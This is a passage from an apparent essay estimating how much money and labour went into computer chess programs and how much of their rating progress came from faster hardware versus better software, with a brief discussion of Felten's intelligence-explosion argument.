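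A price in dollars understates the gift in one respect, because few scientists could get such time at all. The astronomer Larry Smarr described the shortage in an appendix to a government panel's report, Lax (1982), *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering*. He wrote that there were about 50 supercomputers in the world and that the first had reached American universities only in the past year. He thought the hardest problems in science needed at least 100 hours on the fastest machine available, and that there was virtually nowhere a visiting researcher could get that much Cray time in a year. Cray Blitz got about a third of that much time for one tournament.

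A team using borrowed computer time could run out of it during a game. Sloan (1999), in *Did Cray Blitz really have a win?*, recalls that this happened at the 1986 world championship, when the Cray Blitz team reported that its time on the host computer was over. Two arbiters studied the unfinished position for two hours and awarded the win to Cray Blitz, which then took the title on tie-breaks. Playing remotely also cost money. At the 1983 championship, the event paid the competing teams' telephone bills, which came to $45,000, more than twice the estimated cost of Cray Blitz's computer time there.

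The Soviet work can't be priced in the same way, because the number of computer hours is unknown and a state institute's computer had no market price that would convert sensibly into dollars. In 1965 the mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time for chess at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow, which evidently bore the cost. Ensmenger notes that the institute's M-20 was one of the few computers that could then play anything like real chess. The head count already includes the team's working time.

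### Belle and the prizes

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon spent very little on hardware for Belle, the special-purpose machine they built at Bell Laboratories. Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* puts the cost at $17,000, about $58,000 in 2026 dollars, and compares it with the $10 million supercomputer that Belle's opponent Cray Blitz used in 1982. This comparison exaggerates the difference in spending, because Cray Blitz's programmers only borrowed their computer. At the hourly price worked out above, 32 hours on the Cray cost about as much as Belle.

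Belle cost much more than its hardware if we count its builders' time. If Thompson and Condon each spent 20% to 40% of their working hours on it for the five years from 1977 to 1982, they put in two to four person-years in total. At $150,000 a year, that time would be worth $300,000 to $600,000 today, or five to ten times the cost of the hardware. Bell Laboratories could easily afford this and, like MIT, could support a chess project without having a budget for one. The Computer History Museum's *A Computing Legend Speaks* describes Thompson's memories of the laboratory's "lavishly funded, curiosity-driven research".

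Prizes added little money. The Fredkin Prize, which Carnegie Mellon administered, had three levels. Chessprogramming wiki lists $5,000 for Belle as the first machine of master strength, $10,000 for Deep Thought in 1989 and $100,000 for Deep Blue in 1997. They total $115,000, or about $250,000 in 2026 dollars. The largest award had been on offer for 17 years when three members of the Deep Blue team split it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*. Over that period the three awards averaged less than $7,000 a year, too little to employ one programmer.

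The best-known bet in computer chess took money out of the field. In 1968 Levy bet several AI researchers £1,250 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* reports that he won. He later offered a prize, which Deep Thought's developers collected in 1989.

### How much did the home market spend on stronger play?

The first chess computers for the home sold as novelties. According to the Computer History Museum's *Computer Chess Boards*, the Chess Challenger from Fidelity Electronics, a maker of hearing aids, was an immediate success even though it played below amateur level. Sales took off in 1979 with the Chess Challenger 7, which cost less than $120. More than 250,000 people bought one, according to a market survey from about 1984 that Perkins (2001) posted to a newsgroup in *Pity the Poor Chess Computer Buyer*. *Fidelity Electronics*,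 an encyclopedia entry on the company, puts sales at about 600,000. The higher figure may include later years.

Sales of the Chess Challenger 7, at $120 each, came to between $30 million and $72 million, or roughly $130 million to $310 million in 2026 dollars. Its rating was about 1150. In 1981 Fidelity released the Elite, whose program had just won a microcomputer championship, and sold all 500 units at $1,000 each. That $500,000 was less than 2% of the lower figure for the Chess Challenger 7. Most of the money came from people who wanted a cheap machine that could play at all.

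A rough calculation suggests that little of this money paid for programming. If Fidelity sold $30 million worth of the Chess Challenger 7 over three years, retail sales were $10 million a year. Three full-time programmers, at a 1980 equivalent of $37,500 each, would have cost about $112,000 a year. This is about 1% of retail sales, or about 2% of Fidelity's revenue if the shops kept half. Fidelity's championship programs in the early 1980s came from Ron Nelson and from Dan and Kathe Spracklen, which fits a team of three. The three-year period and the shops' share are assumptions, but even five times as much spending on programmers would have left more than 90% of the money for factories, parts, advertising and profit.

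Manufacturers also competed on features that didn't improve the chess. Fidelity added a voice to one model, and Players Chess News' *A History of Chess Computers* (1986) calls such features a questionable use of memory that could have made the machines stronger. Novag charged about $1,500 for a model with a robot arm and a rating near 1500.

Customers could not easily check a machine's strength. By the end of 1981 the best models played at a rating slightly under 1600, but most manufacturers advertised them at 1700 to 1799. According to Players Chess News, a company that gave the true figure could not have sold its product. Perkins's survey has several more examples, including a Mephisto upgrade that played worse than the program it replaced. Manufacturers had less reason to pay for real improvements if exaggerated claims sold just as well.

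But competition for serious players did push companies to hire better programmers, and their machines quickly improved. The Spracklens' Sargon 2.5 appeared in rival machines at a rating of about 1500, some 300 to 400 points above anything previously on sale. After the Spracklens moved to Fidelity, the rating of Fidelity's best machine rose about 200 points in a few months. Players Chess News concluded that the individual programmer was the most important factor in sales to tournament players, even at companies worth millions. These rating gains were much faster than the 40 or 50 points a year in the long-run record. But the machines were catching up with mainframe programs, which had already passed 2000, and the gains came from two skilled people moving to a company that had lacked them, which did not increase the number of programmers in the field.

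Software for home computers needed even fewer people. One programmer, Jennings, wrote MicroChess and quit his day job when orders grew. *Commodore Advert*, a page on the history of home computers, describes MicroChess as the first game to sell more than 10,000 copies and says it sold several million in ten years. That total is hard to trust without sales records, but even 100,000 copies would have been a lot for one person's program.

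Cheap software also helped to end the boom. Sales of dedicated chess computers fell in the late 1980s because customers could buy a comparable program for a home computer at a fraction of the price. Spacious Mind's *FIDELITY WELCOME MESSAGE* reports that Fidelity had made huge losses by 1989, when its German rival Hegener & Glaser bought it. According to the encyclopedia entry, however, the owner sold when the company's value was at its peak. Both versions suggest that the market's best years were ending. Revenue is unknown for Hegener & Glaser, Novag, Saitek (earlier called SciSys) and ChessBase, which sold programs for PCs. Their programming teams seem to have been as small as Fidelity's. For example, Richard Lang alone programmed the Mephisto machines from Hegener & Glaser that ended Fidelity's run of microcomputer championships after 1984.

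### The total

The table lists the main items by source. The first and last dollar amounts overstate spending on chess programming, because the first paid for all of MIT's AI work under Project MAC and the last went mostly to things other than programming.

| Source | Period | Dollars of the day | 2026 dollars | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project MAC's spending on AI | 1960s | $770,000 a year | $8 million a year | documented; share for chess unknown |
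| Grants specifically for chess | all | – | – | unknown |
| Cray's computer time for Cray Blitz | 1981–91 | $230,000 | $700,000 | inferred |
| Telephone bills, world championship | 1983 | $45,000 | $150,000 | documented |
| Belle, hardware | by 1982 | $17,000 | $58,000 | documented |
| Belle, builders' time | 1977–82 | $75,000–150,000 | $300,000–600,000 | inferred |
| Fredkin Prize, all levels | 1980–97 | $115,000 | $250,000 | documented |
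| Soviet computer time | 1960s–70s | – | – | unknown |
| Retail sales, Chess Challenger 7 | from 1979 | $30–72 million | $130–310 million | inferred |
| Sales of other manufacturers and PC programs | from 1977 | – | – | unknown |

The next table estimates the total from the people and machines at work, because adding these items would miss most of the teams and count sales that had nothing to do with progress. It prices each full-time equivalent at $150,000 a year in 2026 dollars, including overheads, whether or not anyone paid the person. It assumes that a team with a large computer used it for 50 to 200 hours a year, which fits the hours known for Chess and Cray Blitz, at $300 to $1,000 an hour in 2026 dollars. Cray time would have cost about $2,000 an hour, but most teams had cheaper machines.

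The estimate counts all the programs of 1967 and 1977 as using large computers, along with half of those in 1986 and eight in 1995. For 2005, it allows each author $500 to $2,000 a year for a PC. Every figure is inferred, and the estimates are in millions of dollars. They exclude IBM's spending on Deep Blue, which is covered separately.

| Year | Working time (2026 dollars) | Computers (2026 dollars) | Total (2026 dollars) | Total (dollars of the day) |
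|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 0.3–1.8 | 0.1–2.0 | 0.4–3.8 | 0.04–0.4 |
| 1977 | 1.2–4.8 | 0.3–8.0 | 1.5–12.8 | 0.3–2.3 |
| 1986 | 2.4–9.8 | 0.2–6.2 | 2.6–16.0 | 0.9–5.3 |
| 1995 | 2.0–11.4 | 0.1–1.6 | 2.1–13.0 | 0.9–5.9 |
| 2005 | 1.5–12.6 | 0.1–0.6 | 1.6–13.2 | 0.9–7.8 |

If each year is typical of its decade, the effort from the 1960s to the 2000s cost between about $80 million and $590 million in 2026 dollars. People spent much less than that in cash, because hobbyists worked for free and computer owners lent time they could not otherwise have sold.

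### Was chess small next to the rest of AI?

At the beginning, the rest of AI was tiny too, and games were a large part of the field. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 (about $90,000 today) to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name. According to *A Checkered Past*, at least seven of the twenty people who attended had written a program to play chess, draughts or noughts and crosses.

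By 1967 AI had grown much faster than chess. MIT's Project MAC spent $8 million a year on AI in 2026 dollars, between two and twenty times the estimated cost of all chess programming in the world. The National Research Council lists Carnegie, Stanford and SRI as other American centres with similar support. If each received as much as MIT, which is only a guess, chess cost between 1% and 12% as much as the four together. Even these percentages overstate the relative size of chess, because its total includes unpaid evenings and spare machine time, while the AI figures are budgets.

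The gap was even wider in the 1980s. A paper in the appendices to Lax put the planned budget of Japan's Fifth Generation project, an attempt to design new computers around AI, at about $500 million over at least ten years. That is up to $50 million a year, or $170 million in 2026 dollars. Spending on chess in 1986 was between 2% and 9% of that, and the Japanese project was only one of the large AI programmes of its time. The percentages are rough because the project involved building computers as well as research, but no reasonable correction would make spending on chess look large.

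### Was spending constant?

Spending on chess programs was small throughout, but it varied. Between 1967 and 1986, the low estimate rose about sevenfold in real terms and the high estimate about fourfold. From 1986 to 2005, the low estimate fell by 40% and the high estimate by just under 20%.

This result largely repeats the head count, so it should not count as a second confirmation. Working time makes up at least three-quarters of every low estimate, so any mistake in the number of people carries over into the dollars. Spending on computers is more independent of the head count, and it followed a different course. It probably peaked in the 1970s or 1980s, while teams depended on mainframes, and then fell to very little once a PC was enough, even though the computing power available to a team kept growing.

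The home market looks the most like an investment surge. Customers had spent nothing on chess computers before 1977, and within about three years they were spending tens of millions of dollars. Most of that money never reached anyone who was trying to improve a program, which weakens the argument, which defenders of the chess evidence might make, that the long-run trend hardly moved despite the spending. If a third of program authors in 1986 were professionals working at least half time, as assumed earlier, the money that did reach them was worth $1.4 million to $5.4 million that year in 2026 dollars. This was still a real surge, since commercial pay for chess programmers had been close to zero ten years before. It paid for the equivalent of 9 to 36 full-time people, divided among competing firms.

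## How much of the progress came from faster computers?

Between 1967 and 1986, the work going into chess programs grew perhaps five- to sevenfold, and over the next two decades it hardly grew at all in full-time terms. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the computing power programs used in play grew 38% a year, which amounts to about 450-fold in each of those two periods. "Constant effort" may therefore be an accurate description of the programmers' work after 1986 but badly wrong for total inputs, which include computing power.

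Computing power grew enormously, and defenders of the chess evidence can point out that progress stayed gradual anyway. But this growth was fairly steady, so it was not an investment surge, meaning a rise much faster than the earlier trend. Chess programmers also had little to do with it. If faster chips produced most of the gain in ratings, the record mainly reflects the pace of the chip industry, and a larger chess workforce could have sped up only the rest of the gain.

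### The same program at different depths

Ken Thompson ran the simplest test in 1982, when he had copies of Belle play one another. Each copy searched one ply (one move by one side) deeper than the last. The software was otherwise the same, so only depth could explain the results, and a faster computer can search deeper in the same time. Ernst Heinz, who wrote the program DarkThought, summarised this experiment and its successors in a newsgroup discussion, Arsenault (1999), *Suggested chess experiment*.

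| Year | Program | Games | Average gain in Elo | Elo per doubling of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 100 | 246 per ply | 95 |
| 1983 | Belle | 300 | 217 per ply | 84 |
| 1988 | Techmate | 6,882 | 156 per doubling | 156 |
| 1990 | Hitech | 1,056, including a simpler version | 195 per ply | 75 |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | 450 | 109 per doubling | 109 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 480 | about 200 per ply | 77 |

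For experiments that varied depth, the last column is based on an estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn, quoted by Grace, that searching one more ply requires a computer six times as fast, or about 2.6 doublings of speed.

Prost uses the figure of 200 points a ply to explain why ratings rose in a straight line. Each extra ply multiplies the work, so exponential growth in computing power adds plies, and therefore Elo points, at a steady rate. At 38% a year, computing power grows sixfold, enough for one more ply, in about five and a half years. A gain of 200 points over that time is 36 a year, almost all of the 37.6 points a year that Thompson and colleagues measured, so better software would have contributed next to nothing.

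That can't be right, and the depth experiments have several weaknesses that would exaggerate the effect of hardware or hide a decline in it. Many of the matches had only 16 or 20 games. A 16–4 win suggests a gap of 240 Elo, but if we ignore draws, the true gap could easily be anywhere from 60 to 420. Heinz says measuring a difference of 70 points takes about 500 games, and he calls both Belle results statistically insignificant.

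Playing a program against other versions of itself also inflates rating differences. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, reports that version 13 of the open-source engine Stockfish was 631 points ahead of version 3 in the developers' own matches, but 379 ahead on a rating list that includes many other engines. If Belle's results were inflated by the same proportion, its 217 points a ply would be about 130, or 50 for each doubling of speed.

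The gain from each ply may also shrink as programs get stronger. Condon and Thompson's second experiment showed signs of this, and Regan places the decline beyond a depth of seven. Grace reports that it began above a rating of about 2000, which the best programs reached around 1980. If so, 200 points a ply might be roughly right for the first half of the climb and too high for the second. Heinz thought that none of the experiments had settled the question.

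Hans Berliner's team at Carnegie Mellon tested the value of software in a similar way. They removed king safety and other specific chess knowledge from their program Hitech and called the simpler version Lotech. Robert Hyatt, who posted the results in Arsenault's discussion, concluded that Lotech had to search nine plies deep to play as well as Hitech at six. If each extra ply takes six times the computing, Hitech's extra knowledge was worth a 216-fold increase in speed. This estimate overstates the value of software, because the matches were played at fixed depths and any extra time Hitech needed to apply its knowledge wasn't counted. It is also very rough, because each match had only 16 games. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that software contributed almost nothing.

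### Two estimates for the whole climb

Grace estimates that hardware accounts for about half of all progress. She takes the total gain, works out roughly what faster computers should have added, and credits the rest to software. Her figure of 30 to 60 Elo for each doubling of hardware comes from a list that rates the engine Rybka on different numbers of processors. If computing power grows 38% a year, it doubles every 2.2 years, so hardware would have added between 14 and 28 points a year, or about 30% to 55% of the total annual gain of 50 points.

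Grace also measures software progress directly by comparing engines on equal hardware. Rybka 1.1 was the best engine of 2006. By 2013 the best engine, Komodo, was 256 points stronger with the same number of processors. That is about 37 points a year from software alone, although nearly all of the gain came in one jump. Both of her figures describe strong modern engines, and doubling the speed probably helped the weak programs of the 1960s and 1970s more.

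Thompson and colleagues appear to give hardware a much larger share. They compared ratings with computing power for programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. The Deep Blue team had used a similar figure, 200 points, in planning its machine. Differences in computing power explain 88% of the variation in ratings, which leaves 12% for everything else, including better software.

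The 12% doesn't measure software's share of the progress. A program from 1990 had both a faster computer and better software than one from 1970, and a comparison that includes only computing power counts the effect of both as the effect of computing power. If software had contributed half of the gain at a steady pace, computing power would still have explained nearly all the variation, because a program's computing power would have roughly indicated its year and therefore how good its software was. The figure for computing may also include some software because Thompson and colleagues relate ratings to the number of positions that a program examines, which programmers can increase by writing faster code.

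### Modern software on old computers

A better way to separate the effects of hardware and software is to run new software at old speeds or old software at new ones. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, limited Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, to the number of positions that older computers could have examined. At the speed of a 486 PC from 1994, Stockfish 8 matched Kasparov's rating of about 2850. Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chips when it beat Kasparov in 1997.

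Hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of a general indicator of processor speed, and the date moved to 1997. Programs actually available for PCs reached that level in about 2006, so by this estimate better software was worth roughly nine years of progress.

In the 2021 experiment, Hippke halved the engine's computing twelve times and recorded how much strength it lost. Grouping the halvings in fours gives three sixteenfold cuts:

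| Positions examined per move | Rating | Elo lost | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 97 | 24 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 403 | 101 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 899 | 225 |

The individual steps are noisy, but noise can't explain a ninefold difference between the top and bottom rows. Doubling the speed helps a weak player a great deal and a very strong one very little. This explains much of the disagreement between the estimates, since Belle played at the lower end of the range and Grace's Rybka figures come from the upper end. Where the gains fall off also depends on the engine. A doubling added less than 70 points above about one million positions a move for Stockfish 8, and above about four million for Houdini 3.

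Hippke also ran the test in the other direction with Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the newer one. Good processors for under $1,000 had become only eight times faster in those eight years, and an eightfold increase in speed gave Stockfish 3 189 more points. Hippke compares this gain with the gap between the versions, 379 or 631 points depending on the source, and concludes that computing explains 30% to 50% of the progress.

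That share is too high. The 379 and 631 points are gaps between the two versions on equal hardware, so they measure software progress alone. Total progress also includes the 189 points from faster hardware, which makes hardware's share 189 out of 568 (33%) with the lower figure and 189 out of 820 (23%) with the higher one. With that correction, the experiment is fairly good evidence that software contributed most of the recent gains, although all the games were very fast, lasting 30 seconds or less.

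### Fritz in 1995 and Stockfish 8

Hippke did some of this work in response to a prize offered by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) wanted to separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. He proposed two matches. One would show how little computing a new engine needs to beat an old one on the old engine's hardware. The other would show how much computing the old engine needs to beat the new one on modern hardware.

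Christiano then used Hippke's results to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world championship. A team could have won that year with about one-fiftieth of Fritz's computing if it had used the newer software, or for far less than a thousandth of the winner's computing cost if it had used modern computers. He concluded that software had been several times less important than hardware.

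The figure for hardware is plausible. In the benchmarks that Hippke collected, Stockfish 8 examines 6,200 positions a second on a Pentium from 1995 and 71 million on a good home processor from 2021, an increase of about 11,500-fold. Ratings depend on the number of doublings, so it makes more sense to compare doublings than the factors themselves. The software factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, while a hardware factor of 1,000 is 10 doublings and one of 11,500 is 13.5. Measured this way, hardware contributed about twice as much as software, or a little more.

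The answer reverses if we instead ask how to reach the strength of 2015 engines. Christiano notes that it is basically impossible to scale the old software up that far. Suppose, for example, that an old engine gains 100 points from the first doubling of its speed, 50 from the second, 25 from the third, and so on. It can never gain more than 200 points in total, however fast the computer. If a new engine is 250 points stronger, no amount of computing would let the old one match it, and software would seem to account for all the progress. Yet the new engine might reduce the computing needed to play at the old engine's original level by only a factor of 50.

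Real engines show the same asymmetry. Regan describes an experiment in which a current engine on a smartphone trounced a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster. A decade of better software was worth more than a 50-fold increase in hardware speed at that level of play, while about two decades of better software were worth only a 50-fold increase at the 1995 level.

Part of the reason is that programmers write for the computers they have. Nobody in 1995 had much reason to make Fritz play well at a thousand times its normal speed. Some later methods would have been little use on 1995 computers. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on slow hardware. When programmers find a way to use computing that has only just become affordable, the gain depends on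 both the programmers and the computers, and there is no correct way to divide it between them.

Faster computers also help people write better software. Programmers used to choose by hand how much weight an engine should give to factors such as king safety, but Regan notes that they now set these weights by massive testing. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 partly to avoid this effect, because later versions include a neural network, which takes a lot of computing to train. His choice removes only part of the effect, since Stockfish's developers already relied on large numbers of fast test games. Some of the credit that software gets for the 50-fold saving should therefore go to the computers that played those games.

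### Did investment in software grow faster?

Christiano says that software came out behind "despite much faster scale-up of investment in software". He appears to be comparing the growth of investment in chess software with that in computer hardware. If investment in chess software grew much faster and still achieved less, this would suggest that extra programming effort brought poor returns, which would weaken the objection from effort.

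He gives no figures, and the estimates of people and money don't support his claim for the first half of the period. From 1995 to 2005, the workforce stayed at roughly 10 to 80 full-time equivalents, and spending hardly grew. The estimates stop in 2005, and investment may well have grown between then and the release of Stockfish 8 in 2016, especially if we count the computers that volunteers lent for testing. His remark would fit 1967 to 1986 better, when effort grew by about 10% a year, but Fritz came later. To check the comparison properly, we would also need to know how fast investment in chip research grew.

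The size of the investment matters as well as its growth, and the effort put into chess software was tiny compared with the chip industry. If the effort of 1995 to 2005 had continued at the same level until 2016, chess programs would have taken between about 240 and 1,700 person-years of work in that time. That is very little for a 50-fold saving in computing. Software may have contributed less than hardware to winning at the 1995 level, but it almost certainly contributed far more per person working on it.

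### How much could more programmers have changed?

A larger chess workforce could have sped up only the share of progress that came from software. If hardware and software each contributed 25 of the 50 Elo points gained per year, as Grace's estimate implies, then doubling the pace of software progress would have raised ratings by 75 points a year. The 2,000-point climb from beginner to champion would have taken 27 years instead of 40. Finishing in 15 years would have required 133 points a year, with software improving more than four times as fast, and finishing in ten would have required software to improve seven times as fast.

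A better-funded field could also have bought more computing, but a bigger budget brings only a one-off gain unless it keeps growing. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing. On that basis, a team that always had ten times the usual computing would have been about five or six years ahead of everyone else, but would have improved at the same rate.

This calculation treats hardware and software as separate, though they weren't, and the even split is only a rough average. It still shows that the critics need a strong version of their third premise, not just the claim that more effort would have helped. To explain why the climb took four decades instead of one, they need software progress to respond strongly to effort, or a surge large enough to bring forward many years of hardware progress.

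### Exponential inputs and linear ratings

Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in a January 2018 post for CITP, the university's technology policy centre, that chess ratings had risen in a remarkably straight line for more than 30 years. Over the same period, he wrote, computing power grew exponentially and algorithms improved at a similar rate. He drew the more general lesson that exponential improvement in the inputs had produced only linear improvement in the output.

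Felten used this against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. If designing machines is like chess, so that a machine's rate of progress as a designer depends on the logarithm of its intelligence, then after a time T its intelligence will have grown roughly in proportion to T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. He claimed only that machine design could plausibly work this way, and that believers in an explosion had to show that it doesn't.

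Some readers replied that a steady rise in Elo is really exponential improvement. Felten took up the point in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) by defining a second scale, ExpElo. To get a player's strength S on such a scale, raise 10 to the power of the Elo rating divided by 400. The expected score of player A against player B is then

S_A / (S_A + S_B).

Elo ratings can be converted to a scale that makes exactly the same predictions but depends on the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference. A player who is twice as strong on this scale leads by 120 Elo points and should score two-thirds of the points. A gain of 50 Elo points a year is 33% annual growth in strength, not far below the 38% annual growth in computing power. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power added 242 Elo points, which is a fourfold gain in strength. Measured this way,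 exponential growth in computing power has produced exponential growth in strength.

Felten's forecast also changes a good deal. If ten times the computing gives a fourfold gain, strength grows as computing to the power of 0.6. If a machine's rate of progress likewise grows as its intelligence to the power of 0.6, rather than as the logarithm of its intelligence, then its intelligence grows in proportion to time T to the power of 2.5. Multiplying the time by ten then multiplies intelligence by about 300. This is still slower than exponential growth, so there would be no explosion in Felten's sense, but it is much faster than linear growth.

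Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it in arguments about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide. These reasons show that Elo is convenient for sorting human players, but not that a gain from 2600 to 2800 is as much progress as one from 1000 to 1200 in any sense that matters for designing machines. One reader, Sami Liedes, argued that we only have an order of players from worst to best, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess", though he thought other tasks, such as recognising images, had natural measures.

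Grace had suggested a more useful test five years earlier. To predict whether self-improvement would accelerate, she wrote, we should probably measure the output in the same way as the inputs. For chess software, this means asking how much computing an improvement saves. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure the productivity of research, does this for Stockfish. It converts an Elo gap of ΔE into a gain in software efficiency of

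exp(ΔE / 142.987),

so that about 99 Elo points are worth a doubling. Hippke's two versions of Stockfish provide a check. The formula gives a 14-fold gain for a gap of 379 points and an 83-fold gain for 631, and the gain that Hippke measured directly was about 32-fold. The conversion is therefore only good to within a factor of two or three, and Hippke's halving experiment suggests that no constant rate could hold from beginner to champion. But it avoids the question of whether Elo is natural, and on this measure steady gains in Elo from software are exponential growth in efficiency.

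Another problem with Elo is that ratings have a ceiling, because no player can do better than perfect play. Felten, citing Regan's research, put that ceiling at about 3600, and he expected progress to level off within a few years on either scale. Extra computing may have helped less at the top of Hippke's table partly because little room for improvement was left, so that result is poor evidence about tasks that aren't near such a limit.

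Programs took about forty years to get from beginner to world champion, whether we measure their strength in Elo or ExpElo. Grace's argument that the human range is wide depends only on how long this took. Felten's argument also depends on strength rising in a straight line over time, which it does only in Elo.

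## What happened when a project got far more resources?

If chess programs improved slowly because little effort went into them, then a project with far more people, money or computing should have jumped ahead of the trend. Three chess projects had far more: IBM's Deep Blue, the open-source engine Stockfish once volunteers began lending it computers, and AlphaZero, from Google's AI company DeepMind. None got more than about three years ahead of the earlier trend of 50 Elo a year, and Deep Blue was slightly behind it. The engine Rybka and a small neural network called NNUE brought similar gains with hardly any extra resources. In Go, however, DeepMind got perhaps ten years ahead of the trend that individuals, pairs and university groups had set.

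### From a student project to Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of work Feng-hsiung Hsu did as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), he recalls reading that Belle gained about 200 rating points for each extra ply. Belle was then about 800 points below the world champion, so it seemed to need four more plies to match him, or about a thousand times the speed. Hsu and his fellow students thought a machine that fast would be interesting, but they doubted that speed alone would beat the champion.

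In 1985 Hsu fitted a version of Belle's move generator, which had taken up four circuit boards, onto a single chip. He allowed himself six months because Belle's builders had taken that long. His team then had seven weeks to get their first machine, ChipTest, ready for the 1986 ACM tournament, where it examined about 50,000 positions a second and won half its games. A year later it examined 300,000 to 400,000 positions a second and won the tournament. Hsu's adviser then gave the students about $5,000 to build Deep Thought. Regan names Hsu, Thomas Anantharaman and Murray Campbell as having worked on these machines, and says Mike Browne and Andreas Nowatzyk joined them for Deep Thought.

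Deep Thought played at a level of 2551 in its first tournament against humans, in May 1988. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives a rating above 2650 over 25 games, but on the American scale, which had diverged from the international one. If we use 2550, the best machine had gained 350 points in the five years since Belle's 2200 in about 1983. At the trend rate, the gain would have been 250, so a few students with a clever chip and very little money were about two years ahead of the trend.

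After IBM hired Hsu and Campbell in 1989, the budget grew enormously but the team stayed small. The Computer History Museum's photograph caption *The core Deep Blue team* names only Hsu, Campbell and Joe Hoane, who worked on the parallel search. Another of the museum's captions, *IBM Deep Blue Team*, adds the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, Jerry Brody and C.J. Tan, for a total of six. According to that caption, IBM wanted to promote its image as a leader in computer technology.

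The newspaper article *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later* (Alterio 2007) puts the cost to IBM at about $5 million, or roughly $10 million in 2026 dollars. It gives no breakdown, but the figure is plausible. Three to six people at $150,000 a year each would have cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million over eight years, which leaves a few million for chips, computers and matches. IBM also offered $1.1 million in prize money for the 1997 match, according to *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga 2007), but $700,000 of that was for the winner, and IBM's own machine won. Spread over eight years, $10 million is $1.25 million a year, which is between 10% and 60% of the estimated cost of all other chess programming in 1995.

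Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second. The 1997 Deep Blue sustained 200 million, nearly 300 times as many. Estimates of its strength range from 2700 to 2850:

- Moravec's chart gives it 2700 to 2750, which Regan notes is well under the line through the earlier machines.
- Deep Blue scored 2 points out of 6 against Kasparov in 1996 and 3.5 out of 6 in 1997. If we pool the matches, although IBM improved the machine between them, its score of 46% suggests a rating about 30 points below his, or roughly 2760.
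- Regan's estimate from its moves in 1997, mentioned earlier, is 2850.

If ratings had followed the trend from Belle's 2200 in 1983, they would have reached 2900 in 1997, so Deep Blue was one to four years behind the trend. Most of the rating gain from Belle to Deep Blue had come by 1988, before IBM was involved.

IBM's machine was nevertheless well ahead of what ordinary budgets could buy. Regan lists two drawn matches between commercial programs and the best human players: Deep Fritz against Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and Deep Junior against Kasparov in 2003. In Hippke's comparison, PC programs reached Kasparov's level only in about 2006. IBM's money therefore bought a lead of five to nine years over commercial software. This lead doesn't appear as a jump in the long-run trend of the best machines because the trend already included expensive ones, such as Cray Blitz.

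### How much did Deep Blue's speed buy?

Deep Blue comes closest to a test of more computing without a new method. It was about 1,250 times as fast as Belle, which examined 160,000 positions a second, and its search followed the same basic design. Its gain of 500 to 650 points over Belle equals 160 to 210 points for each tenfold increase in speed. Hsu's early estimate of 800 points for a thousandfold increase implied about 267 per tenfold increase, and Thompson and colleagues found 242 across the whole record. More computing brought a large improvement, but less than either figure implies.

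Even this isn't a pure test of speed, because the team also improved the machine's knowledge of chess. They had decided this was its main weakness after losing to Kasparov in 1996. Hsu writes that more software work could have made the machine two to four times faster, but they worked on its chess knowledge instead. Benjamin played against it daily, taking back moves until he found a weakness, and the team then adjusted how it scored positions.

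The gains were also uneven. From Belle to Deep Thought, a fourfold or fivefold increase in speed came with a gain of 350 points, whereas the next 300-fold increase came with a gain of only 150 to 300. In an overview of the project, Hsu and Campbell suggest reasons why two later machines did not fit the curve predicted from search speed. One is that selective search, which follows some lines much deeper than others, had worked badly on the slow computers of Belle's day but was common in top programs by the late 1980s. They also suspect that machines that search deeply need different chess knowledge.

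Regan describes two forecasts from 1990 that show how widely experts disagreed about what a surge in computing would do. Hsu's group projected a rating of 3400 for a machine that searched 14 or 15 plies, with some lines going beyond 30. Hans Berliner's group concluded that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Deep Blue's performance fell between the two forecasts.

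IBM could have paid for a much faster machine. Hsu points out that at least one computer of the same model had over 4,000 processors, compared with Deep Blue's 30, so money alone could have made the machine more than a hundred times faster. At 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, that would have added 400 points, or eight years of progress. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because Deep Blue's 480 chips already achieved only a fifth of their combined theoretical speed. After beating Kasparov and getting its publicity, IBM retired the machine without trying this.

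### Volunteers' computers and Stockfish

Stockfish had three main authors when the programmer Gary Linscott set up its testing system, Fishtest, in 2013. Anyone can submit a change to the engine, and volunteers' computers then play the changed version against the current one. By 2020 more than a hundred people had contributed code.

Computing power matters here because most useful changes are tiny. A change worth 2 Elo raises the expected score from 50% to about 50.3%. If the two versions draw 60% of their games, it takes about 48,000 games to detect that gain at two standard errors. At half a minute a game, this would take one processor core more than two weeks.

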